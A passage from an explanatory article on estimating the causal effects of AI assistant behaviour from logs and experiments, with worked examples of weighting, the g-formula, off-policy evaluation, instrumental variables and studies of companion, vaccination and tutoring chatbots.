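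Adjusting for loneliness at the start would remove only part of the problem. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may begin talking to the chatbot for an hour a day and finish the month lonelier than before. Because they answered the starting questionnaire before the breakup, the chatbot use would still appear to have made them lonelier.

The companion paper combines the trial with an analysis of conversations on ChatGPT itself. In both, heavy use correlates with signs of emotional dependence, so the pattern is not limited to paid volunteers in a study. The trial does not confirm experimentally that heavy use causes this dependence, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, as people do at home. The same confounder could produce both correlations.

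Randomised data can also mislead when the analysis controls for something the treatment affects. The companion paper associates voice with better well-being "when controlling for usage duration", which means comparing voice and text users who spent similar amounts of time. But the mode may affect how long people talk. Suppose a pleasant voice keeps even contented people chatting for half an hour, while only lonely people type for that long. Among half-hour users, the voice group would then contain a larger share of contented people and look better off, even if voice did nothing for well-being. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem.

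An experiment that compares using a chatbot with not using one comes closer to testing whether chatbots harm people. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

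Guingrich and Graziano also found that chatbot users who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships and tended to have a stronger desire for social connection. These users may have been more open to the chatbot's influence, or more likely to notice and report it. The experiment did not randomly assign users to see the chatbot as humanlike, so it supports the average result much more firmly than this correlation.

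Even the average result is weak evidence about the heavy users who worry researchers most. With around 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of about 0.4 standard deviations. Ten minutes a day is also far below the heaviest voluntary use. To check the correlation in the larger trial, researchers would have to vary how much people use the assistant, perhaps by asking a random half of heavy users to cut down.

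### Both kinds of evidence in one vaccine trial

A trial of chatbots that encourage vaccination shows how far randomisation protects the findings in a single paper. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Their children had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cancer, or the parents were unsure whether their children had had it.

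The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One got no message, and another read official public health material for at least three minutes. The other two spent at least three minutes talking to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to persuade them and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. In one of these groups the chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, and in the other it kept each reply to three sentences.

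Parents then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year. The table gives each group's advantage in points over parents who got no message, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Immediately afterwards | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Public health material | +13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | +5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) |
| Chatbot, usual style | +12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | +3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) |
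| Chatbot, short replies | +8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) | +3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

Both chatbots raised parents' intentions at first, but neither did better than the reading material, and no group reported more vaccinations. The comparison is imperfect because more parents dropped out of the chatbot groups. In each of those groups, more than 30 parents started the session but never gave a final rating, compared with about 10 in each of the others. Sehgal and colleagues filled in the missing ratings statistically, and an alternative analysis gave slightly smaller effects with the same pattern.

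These results concern whole chatbots. To learn which parts of the conversations mattered, the researchers had a language model rate how much the chatbot used each of 23 persuasive strategies in 449 conversations. They ran exploratory regressions of parents' final intention on these ratings, adjusting for each parent's earlier intention and the version of the chatbot. A second set of ratings covered techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change.

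Each coefficient is the difference in intention associated with one extra point on a four-point rating scale. On most strategies, few conversations differed by a whole point, so the last column rescales each coefficient to one standard deviation, a typical difference between conversations.

| What the chatbot did | Coefficient | Standard deviation of the rating | Difference in intention for a typical difference in the rating |
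|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and understanding | −23.5 | 0.28 | −6.6 |
| Evidence-based information | −14.0 | 0.40 | −5.6 |
| Referring parents to trusted experts | +31.0 | 0.14 | +4.3 |
| Personal stories | +49.9 | 0.02 | +1.0 |
| Affirmation (separate regression) | +10.2 | 0.62 | +6.3 |

A designer who read these numbers as effects would conclude that the chatbot should be less sympathetic and tell more stories. The conclusion about stories would be based on very little data, since the chatbots hardly ever told one.

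The figures for empathy and affirmation are harder to reconcile. Empathy was rated on whether the chatbot acknowledged the parent's concerns as valid, and affirmation on whether it validated those concerns or acknowledged the parent's strengths. These criteria overlap heavily, yet one rating goes with much lower intention and the other with much higher.

The difference could arise because the chatbot responds to what parents say. It expresses understanding when a parent voices doubts, and it can praise a parent who is becoming more willing to vaccinate. In one conversation that Sehgal and colleagues reproduce, a parent had simply assumed that the school would offer the vaccine. The chatbot explained how to arrange it, answered a question about side effects and then praised the parent's thoughtful decision. That parent needed little persuasion, and the praise came after the practical problem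 had been solved.

Adjusting for earlier intention does not remove this kind of bias. Two parents may both start with an intention of 20 out of 100, one because she had not thought about the vaccine and the other because he feared side effects. He raises more worries, receives more sympathy and perhaps ends the conversation still at 20, in which case the regression makes the sympathy appear to have kept his intention low.

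Another result fits the same explanation. Parents whose conversations focused on safety concerns reported lower intention to vaccinate than those whose conversations focused on herd immunity, the protection that widespread vaccination gives to people who can't have the vaccine. Parents who worry about safety steer the conversation towards it. Sehgal and colleagues urge caution about all these associations, because parents' replies shaped what the chatbot wrote and the analysis can't separate the effect of the chatbot's content from that of the parents' underlying motivation.

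The random assignment allows a weak check on some of the coefficients. The public health material contained almost no expressions of empathy and nearly twice as much evidence-based information as the chatbots gave. Parents who read it increased their intentions at least as much as parents who used the chatbots. This result is consistent with the empathy coefficient but goes against the evidence coefficient. However, the material was also a fixed text that couldn't answer parents' questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of empathy or evidence.

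The two chatbot versions are more alike, but their ratings also differed. Affirmation averaged 1.99 in the usual style and 1.48 in the short one. If the affirmation coefficient were a true effect, that gap would make intention about 5 points higher in the usual style, and it was actually about 4 points higher. However, the usual style also produced more than twice as many words, and its slightly higher empathy score should have lowered intention by about a point, according to the other regression. The experiment randomly assigned parents to a whole style of reply, so any of its features could have caused the difference.

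## What statistical adjustment of logs can recover

An analyst who has only a log can try to correct for need statistically, as Sehgal and colleagues did when they adjusted for each parent's earlier intention to vaccinate. Such corrections work well when the log records everything that affected both how the assistant treated users and how they fared. If the log is missing any of these factors, the corrected results can be wrong without showing any sign of it.

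### Stratifying and weighting

In the earlier example of 1,000 users, guidance seemed to lower success by 12 points because the assistant gave it mostly to people with hard problems. If the log records which problems were hard, the analyst can *stratify*, which means comparing guided with unguided users separately at each level of difficulty. Both comparisons then show the true gain of 20 points.

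*Inverse-propensity weighting* gets the same answer by counting each user as 1/p users, where p is the propensity of the treatment that user received. The assistant guided only 10% of users with easy problems, so each guided user in that group counts as ten.

| | Users | Successes | Propensity | Weight | Weighted users | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, guided | 450 | 225 | 90% | 1.11 | 500 | 250 |
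| Easy, guided | 50 | 45 | 10% | 10 | 500 | 450 |
| Hard, unguided | 50 | 15 | 10% | 10 | 500 | 150 |
| Easy, unguided | 450 | 315 | 90% | 1.11 | 500 | 350 |

After weighting, 700 of 1,000 guided users succeed and 500 of 1,000 unguided users do. The difference of 20 percentage points is the true effect. Statisticians call the weighted users a *pseudopopulation*. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* explains that the confounders are no longer associated with the treatment in this population. Weighting is most useful when the log records many variables, because strata then become too small to compare. The analyst can instead use a regression to estimate each user's propensity from all the variables at once.

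Both methods need an accurate measure of difficulty. Suppose that the log doesn't contain one, so the analyst has a language model label each problem as hard or easy, and the model makes random mistakes. Stratifying by these labels gives the following results:

| Labels that are correct | Estimated effect of guidance |
|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | −12 points |
| 80% | −6.6 points |
| 90% | +0.5 points |
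| 95% | +7.4 points |
| 100% | +20 points |

If the difficulty labels are right nine times out of ten, the analyst would conclude that guidance makes almost no difference. The assistant rarely leaves users with hard problems unguided, so half of the unguided users in the "hard" group actually have easy problems that were mislabelled. Including them makes the unguided users look more successful than people with hard problems really are.

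However, if the assistant itself used the labels to decide whom to guide, adjusting for them removes the confounding completely, even if they are inaccurate. The analyst needs to know what the assistant responded to, which may differ from what the user needed. Storing the router's scores therefore makes later analysis much easier.

Both methods also need positivity. If the assistant guided every user with a hard problem, the log would contain no unguided users to compare them with, and the weighting formula would divide by zero. The analyst could still estimate the effect on easy problems, but applying that estimate to hard ones would be a guess. A nearly empty group is almost as bad. If just one of the 500 users with hard problems went unguided, that person would count as 500, and the estimated success rate for hard problems without guidance would be either 0% or 100%.

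### Needs that change during a conversation

The difficulty of a problem stays the same throughout a conversation, but whether a student is stuck can change, partly because of what the tutor has already done. Suppose a tutor explains the method at turn 1 to a random half of 1,000 students. The explanation cuts the chance of being stuck at turn 2 from 60% to 20%. The tutor then gives a hint to 90% of stuck students and 10% of the others. Without a hint, stuck students solve the problem 30% of the time and the others 80%. A hint raises both rates by 10 percentage points.

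| Turn 1 | State at turn 2 | Students given a hint | Successes | Students given no hint | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Stuck | 90 | 36 (40%) | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Explanation | Not stuck | 40 | 36 (90%) | 360 | 288 (80%) |
| No explanation | Stuck | 270 | 108 (40%) | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| No explanation | Not stuck | 20 | 18 (90%) | 180 | 144 (80%) |
| All students | | 420 | 198 (47%) | 580 | 444 (77%) |

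The simple comparison in the bottom row makes hints appear to lower results by about 29 points. Controlling for whether the student was stuck corrects this, since a hint adds 10 points in each of the other rows.

But the same adjustment makes the explanation look useless. Stuck students who got a hint succeeded 40% of the time whether or not they had heard the explanation, and hearing it made no difference to the success rates in the other groups either. The explanation works by keeping students from getting stuck, so comparing only students in the same state removes its whole benefit. Being stuck is a confounder for the hint and a mediator for the explanation. An ordinary regression that leaves it out therefore gives a wrong answer about the hint, and one that includes it gives a wrong answer about the explanation.

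*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives another reason ordinary adjustment fails here, called *collider bias*. Suppose half of the students are weak at algebra and the log doesn't record this. Without the explanation, 90% of weak students and 30% of strong ones get stuck; with it, 40% of weak students and no strong ones do. All the students who are stuck despite the explanation are therefore weak, compared with three-quarters of those who are stuck without it. If weak students are also less likely to solve the problem, the explanation will seem to have harmed the students who are stuck. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) points out that situations like this call for special methods even if the researcher has measured every confounder accurately.

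One such method is the *g-formula*, which the statistician James Robins developed in the 1980s. It estimates how students would do if the tutor made the same choices for everyone:

P(success if everyone gets e, then h) = Σₛ P(s | e) × P(success | e, s, h)

Here e is the choice about the explanation, h is the choice about the hint, and s is the student's state at turn 2, which is either stuck or not. The calculation has three steps:

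1. Find how often students are stuck after each choice at turn 1. This gives 20% with the explanation and 60% without it.
2. Find the success rate for every combination of explanation, state and hint.
3. Average those success rates over the two states, using the proportions from step 1.

If everyone gets both the explanation and a hint, the result is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%. The other combinations follow in the same way:

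| | Hint for everyone | Hint for no one |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation for everyone | 80% | 70% |
| Explanation for no one | 60% | 50% |

The formula recovers both effects, 10 points for the hint and 20 for the explanation. It works because it includes the explanation's effect on how many students are stuck, rather than holding the student's state fixed. It then adjusts for that state when estimating what the hint adds.

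The tutor gave explanations at random, so the analyst could also compare students who got one with students who didn't. Those with an explanation succeeded 72.6% of the time and those without 55.8%, a difference of 16.8 points instead of 20. Both figures are right, but they measure different effects. The 20 points are the explanation's effect when everyone gets the same treatment at turn 2. The 16.8 points also include the effect of later hints, which 58% of the students without an explanation got, compared with 26% of those with one. The extra hints made up for part of what the students without an explanation had missed.

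The g-formula can also evaluate a policy that responds to the student. If the tutor explained the method to everyone and then gave hints only to students who were stuck, 72% would succeed (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80%).

The adjustment works because the log records whether each student was stuck, and nothing else affects both the hint and the outcome. In a real conversation, the analyst would need to know, at each turn, everything that affects both the assistant's next reply and the user's result. With dozens of turns, most combinations of events never occur in the log, so the analyst has to fill the gaps with a statistical model of how conversations unfold, and errors in that model can make the answer wrong.

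### The zidovudine study

The classic real case concerns zidovudine, an early HIV drug. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, followed 2,178 HIV-positive men, of whom 1,296 started taking the drug and 750 died. A man's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, helped predict both whether he would start treatment and whether he would die, and the drug in turn affected his later counts. Being stuck has the same double role in the algebra example.

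| Analysis | Death rate on zidovudine relative to no zidovudine | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Adjusted for health at the start | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Ordinary adjustment for health as it changed | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Weighting for health as it changed | 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

Without adjustment, men on the drug seemed to die at more than three times the rate of the others. After adjustment for their health at the start of the study, the drug still appeared to increase deaths, because many men started treatment later, after their health had changed. Ordinary adjustment for these changes gave a death rate ratio of 0.4, but Hernán and colleagues explain that this measures neither the drug's overall effect nor the part that doesn't act through blood counts. Weighting gave a ratio of 0.7, which suggests that the drug cut the death rate by about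 30%.

In the weighted analysis, each man's weight depended on the probability of his whole month-by-month treatment history. After two years, these probabilities ranged from 0.939 down to 0.002, so a man with the lowest probability would count as 500 men. The researchers therefore used *stabilised* weights, which divide a less detailed estimate of the same probability by the full one. This reduced the largest weight after two years to 6.67. The estimated effect hardly changed, and its confidence interval narrowed.

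The weighted result is more plausible than the unadjusted one, but it could still be wrong. The weighting assumes that the researchers measured everything that influenced both treatment and survival, which Hernán and colleagues say would "never be precisely or sometimes even approximately true". They still had an advantage over most analysts of usage logs. Doctors prescribed zidovudine mainly because of laboratory results and symptoms, which a regression can include directly, whereas an assistant's reasons for giving a hint are spread through the text of the conversation.

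### Estimating a new policy from an old log

An operator can avoid summarising that text by recording how likely the assistant was to give each reply. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these probabilities to estimate how well users would have fared under a new policy, from conversations logged under the old one.

Suppose the old tutor gives a hint 70% of the time in a certain situation, and a proposed tutor would give one 90% of the time. The analyst gives each logged conversation with a hint a weight of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each conversation without one a weight of 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The weighted average outcome then estimates how users would do with the new tutor. For a conversation with several turns, *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the weight as a product:

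weight = (new probability of reply 1 / old probability of reply 1) × (new probability of reply 2 / old probability of reply 2) × …

Each probability is for that reply given the history before it. A user who has seen the same history is equally likely to send a given message under either policy, so the probabilities of the user's messages cancel, and the analyst doesn't need a model of how users behave. If the operator has recorded the true reply probabilities, and the new policy never does anything the old one could not have done, the estimate has no confounding bias.

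But these weights soon become very uneven. Suppose the same choice, with the same probabilities, arises at each of ten turns. About 3% of the logged conversations will contain ten hints, and they will carry 35% of the total weight. Analysts measure this unevenness with the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

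For a log of 100,000 conversations, it would be about:

| Turns with a choice about hints | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84,000 |
| 10 | 17,500 |
| 20 | 3,100 |
| 50 | 16 |

Text makes the problem much worse, because the policies can differ on every word. Suppose two models are so similar that each word reduces the effective sample size by only 1%. After one 200-word reply, the effective sample size of 100,000 conversations falls to about 13,000. After ten such replies, it is less than one. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes the same effect and calls it the "curse of the horizon".

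The loss of effective sample size can be severe even for single answers to school mathematics problems. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) evaluated policies that generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. With 3,973 problems, the effective sample size fell to about 25 when N was 256 and about 10 when N was 512.

One remedy, *clipping*, caps the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but reintroduces some bias. Another is to weight each step's result only by the choices made up to that step, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proved that this does not always reduce the variance. A third, from *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019),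 is to estimate how often each policy reaches each state instead of weighting whole sequences. This helps when many sequences pass through the same states, but full conversation histories hardly ever repeat.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested off-policy evaluation on 4,961 real chatbot prompts and five combinations of model and instructions. When they used weighted logs to decide which of two combinations was better, they were right 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but they were still right only 47% of the time. The log had too few replies of the kind that the new models typically write, and smoothing couldn't add them.

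The recorded probabilities were also unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan weighted replies from one model to evaluate an identical copy. Every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the log. Operators should therefore test off-policy evaluation on an unchanged model before using it.

Generating new replies and having a language model grade them worked much better. After Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the grader against a small set of more expensive scores, this method picked the better combination 94% of the time. However, the expensive scores came from another language model, GPT-5, which rated the replies themselves rather than their effects on users. No grader can supply a later outcome, such as an exam mark, for a student who never saw the replies.

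Off-policy evaluation is more practical when the analyst studies a few broad choices instead of whole texts. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) looks only at which tool, if any, a health coaching assistant used and whether its reply was concise or detailed. Ozolcer and Bae estimated the propensities from the log, clipped the weights at 50, and evaluated each turn separately. They did not claim to measure long-term value.

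Replies that used a tool had lower average ratings than the others (4.02 against 4.38 stars), yet a policy of always using a tool scored highest on the study's combined measure. That measure included points for successful tool use, which were unavailable to a policy without tools. On estimated user satisfaction alone, always using a tool scored slightly lower than never using one. The study had only seven users and 280 rated turns, so it is better evidence that the method can run on real conversations than that any particular policy helps people.

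### Checking for confounders nobody recorded

Analysts can't test directly whether they have adjusted for everything that matters, but they can ask how wrong they would have to be. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. Suppose that, after adjustment, hints still seem to lower success by 5 points. The analyst suspects that some students were tired, which the log doesn't record:

bias = (harm done by tiredness) × (share of tired students among those given hints − share among the others)

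If tiredness lowers success by 20 percentage points, it could explain the whole result only if it were 25 points more common among the students who got hints. If it lowers success by 10 points, it would have to be 50 points more common among them. The analyst can judge whether differences that large are believable, for instance by comparing them with the differences in traits that the log records. The calculation shows how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result, but not whether one exists.

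*Negative controls* can reveal that a confounder exists. The analyst repeats the analysis on an outcome that the behaviour could not have affected, such as the mark a student got the week before receiving hints. If students who got hints still appear to have done worse the week before, even after adjustment, the adjustment hasn't made the groups comparable. The analyst can also keep the outcome and replace the behaviour with one that couldn't have affected it. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because some confounders, such as tiredness on the day of the hints, would not have affected the earlier mark.

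### When a user's own action starts the clock

In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) found that when a chatbot recommended a brand to people who had shown no recent interest in it, the share who searched for that brand within a week was 4.3 percentage points higher than in comparable earlier weeks. They had a commercial interest in the subject because they worked at Scrunch AI, a company that analyses how AI answers affect consumers. They acknowledged that some people might already have become interested in the brand during the conversation, and that only randomisation could rule this out.

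*Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (2026), by the same two researchers, examines a more general form of this problem. Someone planning a trip may open three hotel pages, ask a chatbot about neighbourhoods and then run three Google searches. An analyst who starts measuring from the chatbot's answer would credit it with the searches, although the person was already planning and might have run them anyway. The user's current activity determines when measurement starts and also affects what happens next, so it is a confounder that can change by the minute.

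Iannelli and Ai used a negative control to measure this bias. They studied AI answers that came after at least five page views in half an hour. They then chose other moments when the same people had been browsing in a similar way but had received no answer, and treated those moments as if an answer had appeared. Any rise in searches after those moments could not be an effect of AI.

| Searches after each kind of moment | Compared with ordinary moments of the day |
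|---|---|
| Real AI answers | R − Q |
| Moments when nothing happened | P − Q |
| Share of the apparent effect that appears without any answer | (P − Q) / (R − Q) = 76% |

R is the search rate after real answers, P is the rate after the moments when nothing happened, and Q is the rate at ordinary moments. The 95% confidence interval for the share was 64% to 88%, and the researchers registered this analysis before seeing the results. Comparing people with other users who had been similarly active over the previous month gave almost the same share, 75%, because a person's habits over a month are weak predictors of what they are doing in a particular half hour.

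A better method compared each AI answer with other moments when the same person had just been doing similar things. This reduced the apparent effect from 2.87 extra searches an hour to 0.79. A before-and-after comparison was misleading in the opposite direction. People had searched even more in the half hour before the answer than after it, so AI seemed to cut their searches by about half.

AI may not have caused the remaining 0.79 searches. Iannelli and Ai simulated cases in which AI had no effect but the timing of questions depended on details that their matching ignored. The matching then produced a false effect, which a single negative-control test with the same matching could not reliably detect. They also showed that the same log could arise whether or not chatbot answers cause searches, so no test that uses only the log can always distinguish the two cases.

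The findings contradict the usual commercial claim that AI answers drive a lot of later activity, which makes them somewhat more credible coming from this company. But the company doesn't disclose the size of its panel and can't share the raw data, so outsiders can't repeat the main analysis.

The same problem would affect a study of a tutoring assistant. Students open the tutor when they are already working, so they would probably solve more problems in the half hour after opening it than in a random half hour of the day, even if the tutor taught them nothing.

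### Adding a small experiment and replayed outputs

If a log alone can't settle the question, a small experiment may be able to supply what is missing. Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data to compare language models:

- a large log in which users chose their own models
- a small experiment that assigned models at random and recorded the outcomes
- a simulator that reruns each model on stored inputs to show what it would have written

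Their theorem states that the experiment and the simulator are together enough to identify each model's value. Let X be the input, A the model, M its output and Y the outcome for the user. The experiment shows how good each output is for a given input:

r(x, m) = E[Y | X = x, M = m, in the experiment]

The simulator shows which outputs model a tends to write for that input. Averaging r over those outputs gives the model's value for the input, and averaging over inputs gives its overall value:

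q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)], where M comes from rerunning model a on input x

μ(a) = E[q(X, a)]

Suppose that in the experiment, short summaries of a certain article score 0.8 on average and long ones 0.6. When rerun, one model writes a short summary 90% of the time and another 30% of the time. The first model's value for that article is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, and the second's is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66.

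These formulas do not use the large log, whose ratings partly reflect who chose which model. The log's only possible benefit is a more precise estimate of r, and the estimate can get worse if the analyst trusts the log too much.

The experiment would also work in principle without the simulator, because comparing the average outcomes of its randomly assigned groups gives an unbiased estimate for each model. The simulator is useful when the experiment is small, because a rating of one model's output can also inform the estimates for other models with similar outputs.

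The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. Reruns produce the same range of outputs as the live model would, and the experiment includes outputs of the same kinds.
3. The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and a given user would respond to a given output in the same way in both.
4. Once the input and the model are fixed, nothing else about the user affects the output.
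5. The inputs in the experiment are representative of those the operator cares about.

The model must also affect the outcome only through what it writes. This condition would fail if users rated a summary higher because they recognised a famous model's name.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of using the log to estimate r. In their main test, each method recommended one of 20 systems for summarising each news article. *Regret* is how much worse the recommended system is than the best one for that article. The table shows results averaged over 48 settings.

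| How the method estimates the value of an output | Average rank | Regret above the best method in each setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pools the log and the experiment, using the experiment to decide how much to trust the log | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Uses only the log | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Uses only the experiment | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Starts from the log and learns a correction from the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Starts from the log and learns a correction from both | 4.40 | 24.0% |
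| Uses the log to find a compact description of outputs, then learns from the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

No method was best in every case. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 from the experiment, the best method that used the log had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for using the experiment alone. With 200 experimental ratings, using the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. In a second test, on software repairs, the method that came last with summaries was among the best when the score mostly rewarded tidy changes, but it fell behind when the score mostly rewarded fixing the bug.

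Operators still have reason to run an experiment, even though the log alone gave a good result here. The researchers created both the log and the experiment by resampling the same stored outputs, so they chose how strongly users' tastes affected the choice of model. An operator doesn't know how strong that confounding is in a real log. Jin and Syrgkanis themselves advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised test.

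The method also applies only to single-round use, such as summarising one article. In a longer conversation, the user's messages shape the later replies, which violates the fourth assumption. The simulator can rerun a tutor's first reply to "I'm stuck", but if the new reply is a question instead of a hint, the log doesn't contain the student's answer. A simulated student could supply one, but the simulated players in the Othello study were a poor guide to real players.

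## Using chance that is already present in a service

Services leave some decisions to chance for practical reasons, such as sharing out work or saving money. Analysts can sometimes use these decisions to estimate an effect without measuring each user's need, which the methods in the last section required. Researchers call this a *natural experiment* because chance separates similar people, although nobody planned it as a study.

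### Random assignment on a crisis line

The earlier example of the cheerful crisis counsellors comes from a study of Crisis Text Line, where volunteers exchange text messages with people in distress. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the service could get better results by giving more conversations to counsellors with certain habits. They studied the first 80 conversations of each of the 4,861 counsellors who had taken at least that many.

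The study measured two outcomes. The first was the rating texters gave when the service asked them afterwards whether the conversation was helpful. Only 29% of conversations got a rating, and 87% of those ratings were positive. The second was whether the conversation came to a proper close, as 72% did, or ended because the texter stopped replying.

The simplest analysis compares counsellors two at a time and checks how often the one with more of a habit, such as positive language, also has better results. But both the habit and the results depend partly on the texters each counsellor happened to get. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in two steps:

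1. They measured each counsellor's habits in the even-numbered conversations and results in the odd-numbered ones. A congenial texter in conversation 12 may make the counsellor more cheerful, but has no influence on the rating that someone else gives conversation 13.
2. They compared two counsellors' results only within shifts that both had worked. The first step does not help if a counsellor meets the same kind of texter in both halves. For example, suicidal thoughts come up in 28% of conversations at their morning peak and 22% in the afternoon, so a counsellor who always works mornings has harder conversations throughout. Counsellors choose their shifts, but within a shift the service assigns texters to them at random.

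Before these corrections, counsellors who had longer conversations also had many more that closed properly. Most of this association disappeared after the first correction. Conversations that broke off were shorter (20 messages on average, against 28) because they had broken off. After the second correction, the association was no longer statistically significant. Counsellors' positive language also mainly reflected whom they were talking to, so the service should not expect to gain by sending more texters to cheerful counsellors. Writing longer messages and echoing the texter's words were still associated with better ratings.

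The researchers then tested whether habits in a counsellor's first 40 conversations could predict results in the next 40. For each pair of counsellors who later shared a shift, a statistical model predicted which would do better in that shift. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the model knew about the first 40 conversations | Correct about ratings | Correct about proper closes |
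|---|---|---|
| The counsellor's habits | 56.6% | 50.8% |
| The counsellor's past results on the same outcome | 53.1% | 51.6% |

Habits therefore helped somewhat in predicting ratings but hardly at all in predicting closes. The 56.6% probably understates how much counsellors differ, because forty conversations produce only about 12 ratings, spread over several shifts. With so few ratings, which of two counsellors gets the better ratings in a shift often depends on luck.

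In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues replaced each shift's results with those of the top quarter of its counsellors by predicted rating. The share of positive ratings rose in 74% of the 55 usable shifts. The simulation left out the strain that a heavier workload would put on those counsellors.

The ratings may not represent the 71% of conversations that nobody rated. Assignment within a shift is also not perfectly random, because the service prioritises clear cases of suicidal thinking and experienced counsellors can take several conversations at once.

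Even if assignment were perfectly random, chance would decide only which counsellor a texter gets, so it could not separate the effect of one habit from the counsellor's other traits. Counsellors who write longer messages may be more articulate, in which case telling the others to write more would achieve little. Echoing may be a sign of good training. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) reports that all counsellors complete 30 hours of training and learn, among much else, to reframe what a texter has just said. The results therefore support choosing counsellors by these habits, but do not show that training counsellors to adopt them would help.

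### Instrumental variables

Random assignment to a counsellor or a model can show the effect of a single behaviour if the analyst also assumes that the assignment is a valid *instrumental variable*, or instrument. An instrument changes how often the behaviour occurs, is unrelated to users' need, and affects the outcome only through that behaviour.

Suppose a tutoring service balances its server load by randomly assigning 10,000 students to each of two versions of its model. Version B gives hints more readily than version A.

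| Students | Share of students | Hint from A? | Hint from B? | Solve the problem with A | Solve it with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly stuck | 40% | Yes | Yes | 40% | 40% |
| Slightly stuck | 20% | No | Yes | 50% | 60% |
| Not stuck | 40% | No | No | 85% | 85% |
| All | 100% | 40% get one | 60% get one | 60% | 62% |

The log does not record who was stuck. Across both versions, students who got a hint solved the problem 44% of the time and the others 78%, so hints seem to do a lot of harm. The instrumental-variable estimate uses only the bottom row:

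effect of a hint = (difference in results between versions) / (difference in the share who get hints) = (62% − 60%) / (60% − 40%) = 10 percentage points

The two versions treat only the slightly stuck students differently. These are a fifth of all students, so a gain of 2 points overall means a gain of 10 points among them. Economists call the top of the fraction the *reduced form* and the bottom the *first stage*. The calculation relies on four assumptions:

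1. Chance alone decides which version a student gets.
2. The versions differ in how often they give hints.
3. The version affects results only through hints.
4. No student would get a hint from A but not from B.

The analyst can check the second assumption in the log. The third is the least plausible, because two versions of a model usually differ in many ways. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day, and Mistral's chatbot switched to a new version during the study. After the switch, its comments on presidential actions were almost three times as long, and its judgments were more cautious. On five of the eight measures, every daily value after the switch was outside the range of the values before it.

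Dividing by the first stage magnifies any such difference. If version B also explains things more clearly, and this alone raises results by 1 point, the estimate for hints rises from 10 points to 15. If B increased the share of students given hints by only 2 percentage points, the same 1 point would add 50 points to the estimate. Dividing magnifies random error too. Even with 20,000 students and a difference of 20 percentage points in the share given hints, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points.

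The estimate also applies only to the slightly stuck students, whose treatment depended on the version. It suggests that these students would benefit from more hints than version A gives, but it cannot show whether A's existing hints help badly stuck students.

### A lottery and a traffic jam

Few published studies have used chance events like these with AI assistants, and most of those are about speed or access, not what the assistant says. The clearest example is from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found two sources of chance in the site's records.

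The first was a random draw. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money, and when someone repeated a recent question, the draw decided whether the model wrote a new answer or the site replayed a stored one. The developers meant replays to appear gradually, as new answers do, but the way the server handled the two answers shortened the pauses, so most replays filled the screen almost at once.

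Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a vote by 25.8 percentage points, not counting ties. Differences in wording did not cause the drop. Among 265 stored texts that received votes both when new and when replayed, the same text won 57% of the time when new and 29% when replayed. Voters were also more likely to call a text incorrect when it was replayed.

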